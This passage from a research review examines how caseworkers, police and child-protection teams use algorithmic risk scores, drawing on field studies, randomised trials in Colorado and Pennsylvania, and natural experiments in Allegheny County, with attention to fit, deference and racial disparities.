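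The officers' participation didn't prevent this, probably because they joined after others had settled the main questions. The department's managers wanted faster processing and less dependence on labour, and neither the process leader nor the project manager had a background in social work. At SaintA, by contrast, the agency's own clinical leaders had created 7ei.

The managers had a reasonable case. Sweden's population is ageing, and its association of local authorities expected municipalities to need more staff than they could recruit. With the software, people would be able to apply at night, and officers would have more time for difficult cases. Whether the conversation was worth keeping depends on how often it revealed something important. Suppose 1,000 people apply each year and each call takes 20 minutes, or 333 hours in total. If one call in 20 uncovers a serious need, the municipality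 finds 50 people and spends less than seven hours on each, which is surely worthwhile. If only one call in 500 does, it spends about 167 hours for each person found, and home visits to the frailest residents might find more. The municipality could have asked its officers to count these cases for a few months before it started using the software. It could also have let the software order the alarm and had an officer phone the applicant afterwards.

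The study is strong evidence about how the design changed, since the researcher was there when it happened, but much weaker evidence about what happened to applicants. Procurement delays pushed the project into 2020, and the article covers the period before the new system had results, so it doesn't show whether the loss of service that the officers predicted occurred.

### Different users of the same tool

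In *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow returned to children's services and interviewed 13 practitioners about three tools at four sites. The first was a British local authority's dashboard, which raised flags when a child met fixed criteria, such as poor school attendance. The second was a risk score that intake teams in a US county discussed at weekly meetings. The third was a two-page AI-written brief on a family, intended for two other sites in the UK. The five practitioners interviewed at those two sites weren't using it yet, or had chosen not to, so they were describing what they expected to do.

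The title refers to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good-enough decision when time and information are limited. Snow coined "artificing" for doing this partly with an algorithm's output. Nine interviewees did this, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it. Two people are counted twice because they acted differently in different situations. The nine often used the tool as a check. One practitioner in the US county said that a high score on a case she planned to close made her go back through it, even if she didn't change her mind.

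The one person who deferred had said earlier in the interview that even five flags wouldn't guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the interviewee had met and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once. This could be ordinary caution. Nobody said they would drop a case that worried them because the score was low, which would be a more dangerous kind of deference. Still, her change of answer is a reason to distrust what officials say about their own independence, and the true proportion who defer could well be higher than one in 13.

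Practitioners who added intuition to a score didn't always seem to improve on it. Snow described to them a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor attendance, and added that a week earlier staff had closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several said they would be more cautious with the boy because of the earlier mistake. Snow classes this as recall bias, and seven of the nine practitioners who combined tool and judgement showed some bias of this sort. Their caution may be reasonable, since a recent mistake is some evidence that the tool misses children like this one. Snow accepts that the interviews can't rule out this explanation.

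The most useful finding for the question of fit is that colleagues at the same authority responded very differently to the dashboard, whose data were often out of date. One user ignored it. She had complained repeatedly without result, and had once gone to a school to discuss a flagged child and learned that the child had died. Another user had been invited to join a pilot to make the data more current. In the meantime, she used the dashboard to choose which children to discuss and gave partner organisations two weeks' notice to gather fresh information. Staff at SaintA did similar repair work, but hers was more benign because it corrected the information without falsifying anything.

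These two women had the same software, employer and stale data, so the match between tool and agency can't by itself explain why one used the tool and the other didn't. Snow suggests that people are more willing to combine a tool with their own judgement when they understand it, accept that human judgement has limits, see what the tool adds, have a chance to get it changed, and find that it usually agrees with them. Agreement is a poor reason to trust a tool, since one that always agreed would add nothing. The other conditions could be effects of this willingness as much as causes. Someone who has decided to ignore a score has little reason to learn how the tool works, and several of those who ignored the scores wrongly believed that the AI tools couldn't use written case notes.

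Such large differences between colleagues also make comparing sites risky. With only two to four interviews at each, one office could look enthusiastic and another hostile just because of who agreed to talk.

### Context, fit and results

These studies make it very likely that context matters. Similar maps led to different kinds of police work, and staff in several countries and services adapted tools, or wished to, in ways that would have been familiar to Saxena's interviewees in Milwaukee. It is much harder to show that the fit between tool and process caused these differences.

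Berlin and Amsterdam differed in whether officers had training, whether managers monitored compliance, whether specialists acted as intermediaries between the software and street officers, and how far users could adjust the map. Any one of these differences could account for most of the contrast, and a comparison of two cities can't show which one does. Each force's culture may also have shaped its tool. Each developed its own system, and a force that values obedience will tend to commission a tool that issues fixed instructions. Its culture would then explain both the tool and the officers' reaction to it. Because Meijer and his colleagues chose forces that were organised differently, their study shows that similar tools can end up in different roles but not how often this happens.

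Wider comparisons are harder to interpret because more differs between the cases. Giest and Klievink used legal and public documents to compare the Dutch childcare-benefits system with an automated fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency. The Michigan agency laid off about a third of the staff who dealt directly with the public, then had to create new roles to oversee the software after it attracted criticism. The Dutch organisation changed more gradually, but its officials' work changed radically and led to faulty decisions. Giest and Klievink chose the cases partly because the two political systems differ, but the services, software and laws differed too.

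Researchers usually judge fit by how staff use a tool and what they think of it. If "good fit" means that staff find the tool helpful, then staff will find well-fitting tools helpful by definition. To learn whether fit also benefits the public, researchers would need to measure results for the public separately, and none of these studies did.

Police forces have used predictive tools for years without clear evidence that they work. *Beyond Effectiveness* (Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues, 2020) reports no conclusive evidence that predictive policing reduces crime, and the officials interviewed from three German state forces, including Berlin's, didn't claim that their own programmes directly did so. In the Netherlands, the predictive system CAS was an established part of police routines, and its users mostly valued it. The force had revised the algorithm several times, partly in response to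 concerns about discrimination, but began phasing it out on 1 December 2025, ten years after it started. In written answers to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026), the justice minister said that CAS had helped some teams, but its exact operational value was unclear, the criteria set for it no longer met current standards, and fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than the benefits justified.

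## Randomised trials with working officials

Randomised trials can show whether a tool leaves the public better off. Field studies rarely can, though they can show how staff use the tool. In a trial, researchers randomly choose which cases staff handle with the tool and which without. The two groups of people are alike on average at the start, so if one group later does clearly better, the tool is probably the reason.

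Very few randomised trials of algorithmic tools have involved officials doing their ordinary work. Two recent trials in American child protection tracked what happened to the children. An older trial in Swiss employment offices and a simulation in New Zealand mainly provide evidence about whether officials use predictions at all.

### A risk score for screening teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Hotline reports about children there usually go to a team of about five social workers, who meet the next weekday morning. One member looks up records while another takes notes, and the team must decide unanimously whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of reports. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

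The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. It uses a fairly ordinary statistical model trained on about 500,000 past referrals. A child whom the agency later removed has a higher score than one it didn't remove about 76% of the time. A score of 15 means a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 means 48%. The screen showed these percentages too, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores.

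The tool had a small, defined role in the process. A team member opened it after someone had read out the whole allegation, and the investigators who later visited families didn't have it. Nearly all its data came from records the team could already look up, and most of its predictive power came from the household's past dealings with child protection. It didn't use the current allegation. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but left the decision to them. Staff learned in training that the law sometimes determines the decision, whatever the score. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history, and a high score was no reason to investigate something that didn't legally count as abuse or neglect.

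By the definition in the first section, this tool fitted its process well in its inputs, output, timing and authority.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Each household was randomly assigned to the tool group, where teams could see the children's scores, or to a control group, where they could not. Children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one, and they probably looked at it more often. Grimon and Mills counted every child in the tool group, whether or not the team had looked at the score, because teams might have been more likely to look when a case worried them.

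### Fewer injuries

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers didn't have. They chose six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to abuse or neglect. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
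|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

The 21% fall in injuries amounts to 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 fewer admissions, so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large. A combined index of all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a tenth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't.

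There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers had planned to look at the separate hospital measures but not at this index. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish their plans, lists dozens of outcomes, and with that many, a few will usually look good by chance. The researchers added most of the detail on hospital visits in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They found no clear effect on how often people reported the children again, or on how many children the agency removed.

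Other checks are reassuring. All six measures moved in the same direction, and the total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families don't seem to have been avoiding hospitals. For 11% of the children in the tool group, the team tried to see the score but couldn't, and those children did about as well as the control group. The tool probably did reduce harm in this county, but the 21% estimate is a poor forecast of its effect in another.

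The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, so even a much smaller benefit might justify the expense. Grimon and Mills estimate that it spared about 20 children from extreme harm, and that each case of maltreatment costs the government at least $62,500. If they are right, the tool saved the government more than it cost.

### What changed in the meetings

Teams with the tool didn't order more investigations, even for children with high scores, which is odd because the scores did predict harm. The teams must have become better in some other way at choosing which families to visit.

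The best evidence for this comes from the children whom teams decided not to investigate. The agency sent no investigator to these families after that first report, so any later difference in harm should mostly reflect which children the teams had passed over. These children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance, but it suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6% in the control group.

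One explanation is that teams considered what a visit would achieve. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and another visit to those children might have added little. A lower-scoring child whose mother had just moved in with a violent partner might have had a greater need for a visit.

The teams' notes give some idea of how their discussions changed. The researchers trained software to sort notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tried to work out from the topics whether a team had seen a score. They did only slightly better than guessing. They also counted certain words and found that teams with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills conclude that seeing a summary of the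 family's past led teams to ask what was different now.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the registry, the researchers had said they were particularly interested in words about the severity of the current allegation, such as signs of injury, but most of the word groups they reported are different. The screen listed a score for every child in the household, so a note-taker who copied down the scores might have mentioned siblings for that reason alone.

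The tool helped mainly in difficult cases. It reduced harm by about 0.10 standard deviations where the notes contained words like "unclear" or a question mark, as they did for about half of the children, and made no measurable difference for the rest. It also reduced harm in cases with long discussions, but not measurably in cases with short ones. A tool that saves people from searching through old records is likely to help most when they have a lot to think about.

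Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well as the score. If a reminder would have, a card printed with the question "What has changed since the last report?" might have achieved much of the benefit without a model.

### Teams compared with the algorithm alone

Researchers speak of human-algorithm complementarity when people with an algorithm do better than either people or the algorithm alone. The trial directly compared teams with and without the score. It couldn't include a group of children for whom the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened:

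1. They took the children in the control group and ranked them by score.
2. They supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did.
3. Where the algorithm and the team agreed, they used what really happened to the child.
4. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without the visit. This favours the algorithm.
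5. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

Teams with the score did slightly better than this generous version of the algorithm when the assumed benefit was realistic, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for child harm is therefore closer to a tie than to proof of complementarity, though a tie is still a good result for the teams because the comparison favoured the algorithm.

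The comparison of who would face investigation is clearer because it needs fewer assumptions. Following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score investigated. Those teams also investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children. The score seems to have corrected this, since the gap largely disappeared when teams had it. But only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so another trial would need to confirm this.

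Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have made teams investigate the highest-scoring children. When teams could not see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate later suffered far more harm than average, so a rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the children they did not investigate at that level suffered close to the average amount of harm, so showing teams the score had already achieved most of what a rule could have.

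These results are evidence against putting accuracy first, but they apply to only one algorithm. It had no access to the current allegation, which was often the most important information in the case. A newer system that could read the call-taker's notes might do much better on its own.

Grimon and Mills think the missing information may have been an advantage, because staff knew what the score left out and could more easily judge when to disregard it. The agency had deliberately given the tool a narrow set of inputs, partly to remind staff that their own knowledge mattered. Grimon and Mills also suggest that discussing the score as a group helped. Larger teams made somewhat fairer decisions with the tool by some measures, but they didn't clearly differ from smaller teams in how much they reduced harm. Both suggestions are educated guesses, because the trial didn't compare the tool with one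 that used more information, or teams with individual caseworkers.

### More action for the highest-risk children

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. As in Colorado, the score predicted removal within two years and didn't commit anyone to a decision. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes it as a nudge to pay attention to a family.

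When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Little changed for children at lower risk. The county later received fewer new reports of maltreatment about children in the score group, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

In Colorado, high-scoring children got no extra investigations, and the improvement came from choosing better among families on other grounds. In Northampton, the extra action went to the children with the highest scores. The stage of the process may explain the difference. Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate at all, with a limited number of investigators and a legal test to apply to the allegation. Northampton's supervisors were handling investigations and could respond to a high score by arranging help. But the counties, staff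 and services also differed, so either trial might have gone differently in the other county.

A drop in new reports is weaker evidence of safety than a drop in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher might have reported, so some of the drop may come from the placements themselves. Reports can also be a poor guide to harm. In Colorado, hospital visits suggested a clear improvement, while new reports fell by only about 5%, a change that could be due to chance.

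Foster care also separates a child from the family, so more placements are an improvement only if those children needed them. The model makes this harder to check because it predicts placements. Suppose the agency would normally place 45 of 100 children with the top score. If supervisors place 55 because of the score, the model will appear to have underestimated the risk. A new version trained on those records would predict more placements for similar children, whether or not the extra ten were justified.

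### Whether officials use predictions at all

Staff used the scores in both American trials, but other officials have ignored predictions almost completely. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, describe a 2005 trial in 21 Swiss employment offices. In the trial, 146 randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a new tool and 137 did not. The tool predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have in the year after starting each type of programme. For one jobseeker, the predictions were 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The tool showed the best options in green and the worst in red.

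On paper, the Swiss tool fitted the caseworkers' decision well. It compared the options they were choosing between, whereas the Danish caseworkers in the previous section had a prediction of long-term unemployment that gave no guidance on what to do next. Swiss caseworkers could open the tool before or during a meeting, and they kept full discretion. The tool's categories were also broad enough to leave the choice of a particular course to the caseworker, who knew more about waiting lists.

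Caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group's jobseekers but showed them to no one. In both groups, caseworkers chose the programme with the best prediction in 12% of cases. Even when caseworkers had opened the predictions, the researchers found no clear effect on their choices.

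Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that the tool would eventually threaten their independence. A simpler reason may be that the tool served a goal that many caseworkers did not put first. It ranked programmes by employment within a year. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said that their main goal for low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the person's situation, 35% named long-term employment, and only 25% named a rapid return to work, the priority in Swiss law. The tool fitted the decision and the law but not the staff's goals, like the housing rule that Boston's clerks evaded.

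The trial can't show whether the predictions were good, because nobody acted on them. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus to follow the predictions during a pilot. A bonus would be a sensible way to test the predictions, but it would hide the poor fit that made caseworkers ignore them.

*Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project* (Rea and Erasmus, 2017) describes how social workers in New Zealand responded to a prediction in a simulation of the national contact centre that takes reports about children. They read case summaries and decided what to do, then saw an indicator of the child's background risk and could change their decisions. The study compared the same decisions before and after the social workers saw the indicator, so it lacks the main advantage of a randomised trial.

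The social workers changed about 15% of their decisions. Three-quarters of the workers changed at least one, but only 13% changed four or more. When the summary described a serious danger, they disregarded a low indicator, as the designers had hoped. The indicator didn't make social workers more likely to agree about the same case.

High indicators influenced the social workers slightly more than low ones, and Rea and Erasmus warn that the tool could therefore increase the number of referrals. The Colorado tool had no such effect, perhaps because a real office has a limited number of investigators, whereas recommending one more visit in a simulation takes up no investigator's time. People may also change an answer just because someone has given them new information and asked again.

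### Ties between evaluators and developers

Most of these researchers had some connection with the tools they tested. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the Colorado tool and gave Grimon and Mills the scores and the random assignments. The trial is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and their use of outside hospital records is a good safeguard. But a coding error by the implementing partner affected the random assignment of a small share of the children, which the researchers had to correct for. It would be better if the developers had no part in the assignment.

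Some of these trials were run by people who had developed the tool being tested. The New Zealand ministry tested its own indicator. Behncke and colleagues, funded by the Swiss government, evaluated predictions they had produced themselves, and still reported that caseworkers ignored them. In the interview with StateScoop, Baron calls the Northampton tool "our model", which could be loose wording or a sign that the researchers helped to build it. Developers and evaluators also overlap outside randomised trials, as with Vaithianathan in Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), a study of a county where staff could see scores only in the morning.

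Such ties are hard to avoid, because an agency is unlikely to share its records with strangers and the developers know how the tool works. They are still a reason for people with no stake in the result to run a second trial, particularly to test a finding as uncertain as the fall in injuries.

### A trial of fit

All of the randomised trials varied whether officials had access to a tool, but none varied how well the tool fit the process. Whenever a Colorado team could see the score, it appeared at the same point in the meeting, in the same form and with the same authority. The trial is therefore evidence that this tool in this process was better than no tool, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the tool's fit with the process. The score might have helped just as much, or not at all, if the team had received it by email an hour earlier.

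Comparing the trials doesn't solve this. The Colorado teams discussed their tool together and the Swiss caseworkers used theirs alone, but the trials also differed in country, decade, service, training and what the tool predicted.

To test fit, researchers would need to keep the model the same and vary how staff use it in their work. They could change when staff see the score, whether they also see the facts behind it, and how much authority it has. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores can trigger a default decision on whether to investigate, which a supervisor can override, according to the county human services department's report *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A trial could give some teams this default and others the same score as advice.

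The Swiss researchers tried something like this on a small scale by randomly varying the statistical confidence level the tool used to sort programmes into good and bad. This made no difference, but caseworkers were ignoring the tool anyway.

A good trial would also have to separate fit from ordinary improvements to the process. Suppose that in an adapted meeting, someone reads out the allegation and any score, and the team then discusses what has changed since the last report. That discussion might help even without a score. Researchers would therefore need four groups, with results like these invented figures for injury admissions per 1,000 children:

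| | Usual meeting | Adapted meeting |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 166 | 160 |
| Score | 155 | 132 |

The adapted meeting prevents 6 injuries without the score and 23 with it. The difference of 17 is the benefit of matching the tool and the process. If the researchers had left out the top row, they would have attributed all 23 to the match. If both rows showed a gain of 6, the agency should adapt its meetings whether or not it buys the tool.

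Before the trial, people who know the work should also record which version they think fits better and why. Otherwise, the researchers could decide afterwards that whichever version won was the better fit.

The main obstacle is the number of children needed. In Colorado, with 4,681 children, the standard error for injuries was 19 per 1,000. An 80% chance of detecting a fit effect of 17 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level would require a standard error of about 6. Using four groups instead of two also doubles the standard error for the same total number of children. The trial would therefore need roughly 180,000 children, about 39 times as many as in Colorado. A single county could never do this. New Zealand receives reports about some 100,000 children a year, so a national agency might manage it in two or three years.

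The researchers would also have to decide what to randomise. The Colorado trial randomised households, which works when the only difference is whether a score appears on the screen. But a team that learned to ask in meetings what had changed would probably ask it about every family. Similarly, the Swiss researchers randomised caseworkers because someone who saw predictions for some clients might apply them to others. For meetings, researchers would probably have to randomise whole offices, which would require even more children because those in the same office tend to have similar outcomes. Having each office try both kinds of meeting in random order would help, although staff might keep some habits from the first kind after switching.

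A smaller trial could measure things that happen more often, such as whether staff open the tool, how much repair work they do and whether investigators find injuries when they visit. It could show fairly quickly that one version suits staff better, but the larger trial would be needed to show that families benefit.

The large trial could also settle the fourth premise in the argument for fit, that poor fit does more harm than the loss of accuracy a designer accepts to avoid it. Researchers could add a simpler model, such as the four-question decision tree from the German jobseeker study, and test both models in both kinds of meeting. If the simple model in the adapted meeting did better than the accurate one in the usual meeting, designers would have good reason to put fit first, at least in that service.

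## Natural experiments and before-and-after studies

Some agencies have used risk scores in ordinary work for about a decade, so they have records on far more children than any trial has included. Researchers can search those records for a natural experiment, in which a rule or an accident determines roughly at random who gets a tool. If they find none, they can compare an agency's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. Both kinds of study can cover years of routine use, when staff have got used to the tool. But other things change too, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

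### A score that appeared only in the morning

Child-protection teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon, because of a limitation in the case-management system. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, treated this as a natural experiment.

Each team had a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who did this work a few times a month alongside their main jobs. The team had an hour to discuss up to four reports. It could close a report, send the family to an informal assessment or order a formal investigation, which ends with a finding that can put a parent on a state register and keep them out of certain jobs. From December 2021, the supervisor of a morning team could open a screen that showed a score from 1 to 20, a colour and a category from "very low"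 to "very high". The county didn't tell teams what to do about a given score, and asked them to discuss cases as they had before.

Like the score in the Colorado trial, this one estimated the chance of removal from home within two years without using the current allegation, which the law requires staff to judge. If a neighbour reports that Daniel has been alone in the flat for three days, and his family has no history with the county, his score will probably be low however convincing the report is. Haim and Vaithianathan calculate that a rule based on the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But the county could hardly have replaced those decisions with such a rule, because the score does not reflect whether a report meets the legal test.

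The data contain about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child named in one report. One main analysis uses about 22,800 observations to compare reports by whether the tool was available, and another uses 6,845 to compare them by whether the team used it.

The paper concludes that the tool had small effects: teams with access sent fewer low-risk reports forward and used the informal track more, while their decisions about high-risk reports didn't change. However, one passage says that the tool increased the share of low-risk reports sent forward, and the two analyses also give conflicting results. The table below adds up their estimates for each risk category, after the fullest set of statistical adjustments. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of reports that teams sent forward.

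| Risk category | Tool available | Tool used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

The first column is better evidence, because teams may have chosen to open the score when a case worried them. It suggests that the tool moved decisions toward the score at both ends of the risk scale, which isn't what the paper concludes. But the estimate for very-low-risk reports could easily be due to chance, so neither this reading nor the paper's conclusion is secure.

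A more serious problem is that the county's timestamps were unreliable, so Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't label sessions as morning or afternoon before the tool arrived. They describe their method as difference-in-differences, which would compare the change in the morning with the change in the afternoon, but later say the timestamps made this kind of design "impossible to implement". Without the earlier labels, nobody can check whether morning teams had always made different decisions, and they may well have. After the launch, morning teams sent forward 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. If the tool mainly reduced the number of reports going forward, you would expect the opposite. The two sessions probably differed in other ways, such as the kinds of report that reached them. On quieter days, an afternoon team could receive reports that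 a morning team hadn't had time to discuss.

Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded, even though staff opened the tool more often over time. The paper doesn't give estimates for separate periods, so the speed of the decline is unclear. A decline could mean that the tool had failed or that staff had learned everything they could from it. Suppose that before the launch, teams send forward 40% of high-scoring reports. At first, morning teams with the score send forward 50%, and afternoon teams without it still send 40%. A year later, the gap has disappeared. If staff have stopped paying attention to the score, both sessions will be back at 40%. If they have learned which families tend to score highly and remember this in the afternoon, both will be at 50%.

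The paper suggests a stronger rule requiring teams to send high-scoring reports forward unless they give reasons for an override. It presents this as a dilemma for agencies, since a tool that only advises may make no difference, and changing decisions reliably may require such a rule.

### Call screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has had a rule of this kind since it launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the tool the first automated predictive risk model to help staff make child-protection decisions.

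State staff sort reports into two groups. The county must investigate allegations of abuse as state law defines it, so the tool has no part in those decisions. For the rest, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Before the tool, screeners could look up a family's history with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. But they had little guidance on how to use this information, the county couldn't tell whether they had checked it, and they almost never learned what later happened to a child.

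The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. The screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool and gets one of three results:

- If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice without a number. The default is to investigate, and closing the report requires a supervisor's explicit approval.
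- If the score is low and all the children are older, the screen recommends closing the report. The screener can recommend an investigation without special approval. The county added this rule in 2018.
- In all other cases, the screener sees the highest score of any child in the household and there is no default.

Investigators never see the score and work in different offices.

The county at first allowed the tool to score a report only if at least one child in it already appeared in county records, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). Newborns often have no records, even when their parents have long ones, so the tool gave no score for some of the children most at risk. The county dropped the restriction within four months.

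### The Stanford evaluations

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford researchers whom the county hired as independent evaluators, compared about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 from the 18 months after the county fixed the restriction. They measured accuracy among investigated children by the share for whom the county took further action or received another report within two months. That share rose from 42.9% to 46.6%.

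The month-by-month analysis shows a larger gain that faded. Accuracy jumped 10.2 percentage points above its earlier trend at the launch, then lost about 0.28 points a month relative to that trend. At that rate, the gain would have shrunk to about 5.7 points after 16 months. Accuracy had already been falling before the launch, and the faster decline afterwards could be due to chance.

Other results were less encouraging. Among children whom the county didn't investigate, the share with no new report within two months fell slightly, from 85.0% to 84.3%. The evaluators had expected a shared score to make screeners more consistent with one another, but found no significant change among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare. With so few screeners, the evaluators could easily have missed a real change.

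The county had also changed other parts of the process at about the same time. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began making recommendations. The county had required a preliminary home visit whenever a report involved a child under seven, and it lowered this age to four. The accuracy of decisions to close reports fell most among children aged four to six, the group that had lost the automatic visit. The evaluation therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the other changes, and the tool's share of the improvement is unknown.

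In 2023 the same researchers evaluated an updated model in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about a year of decisions from October 2019 with the period before any tool. The share of reports that led to an investigation rose by 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of reports with the high-risk default. They also looked at abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without a score:

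| Change after an investigation | Reports where staff could use the tool | Abuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| County opened a case for services | −8.0 points (−20%) | −3.8 points (−18%) |
| Child removed within 180 days | −2.7 points (−33%) | −1.5 points (−33%) |

Removals fell by a third where the tool was used, but they fell by the same proportion where it had no role, so something else probably caused much of the decline. The evidence for the tool is stronger on repeat reports. Families were slightly less likely to be reported again within 180 days, whether or not the county had investigated them. Repeat reports did not fall significantly after abuse reports.

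Even with this comparison, more than three years separated the two periods, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the second. Schools closed, so teachers saw less of the children they might have reported. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for the pandemic but acknowledge that this can't fully capture its effects. They conclude that the tool and the accompanying policies together brought modest improvements.

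### Racial gaps and the default

Over half of the county's reports involve a Black child, though only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After the tool launched, this gap shrank by 3.3 points. It shrank by a similar amount when the researchers compared reports with the same score.

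The improvement was largest among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which triggered the default. The racial gap in this group fell by 6.0 points, about two-thirds of its original size, and stayed down. Across all reports, by contrast, the gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then grew again.

Part of the change probably came from investigating more white families with high scores, so a smaller gap didn't necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families. To see whether decisions had improved, Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at two kinds of apparent mistake: closing a report about a child who then entered foster care within six months, and investigating a report about a child who didn't. The first kind fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. A county could achieve that just by investigating more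 families, but the second kind also became slightly less common for both groups.

Among the highest-scoring reports, however, investigations that weren't followed by a foster placement became more common. Placement records don't show how many of these families received useful help and how many went through a frightening investigation for nothing.

Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county and still work with the county on other projects. Using abuse reports as a comparison, the researchers estimate that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, but this result is only weakly significant. The comparison is only a partial safeguard, because another county policy that affected only neglect reports could produce the same pattern, although it would also have to affect high-scoring reports the most.

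### Wrong scores and the people who saw them

A technical glitch caused the tool to show call screeners some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the launch. But screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

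This is encouraging, since the screeners didn't know which scores were wrong. They had usually read the allegation and the family's history before running the tool, which may have given them an independent view of the case. An office that showed the score first, or skipped the reading to save time, might lose this protection. The test was fairly mild, though. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the glitch affected a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was generally close to the correct one.

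Interviews with call screeners suggest why they departed from scores. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that workers relied on details the model didn't have and on their own beliefs about its strengths and weaknesses. Workers also knew that the score estimates the chance of removal over the next two years, while they had to decide whether a child was safe now. They felt organisational pressure over how they used the tool, so agreeing with a score didn't always mean they believed it.

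In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) combined interviews with four years of a county's decisions. They estimate that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone, compared with 9% when workers made the decisions. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm missed.

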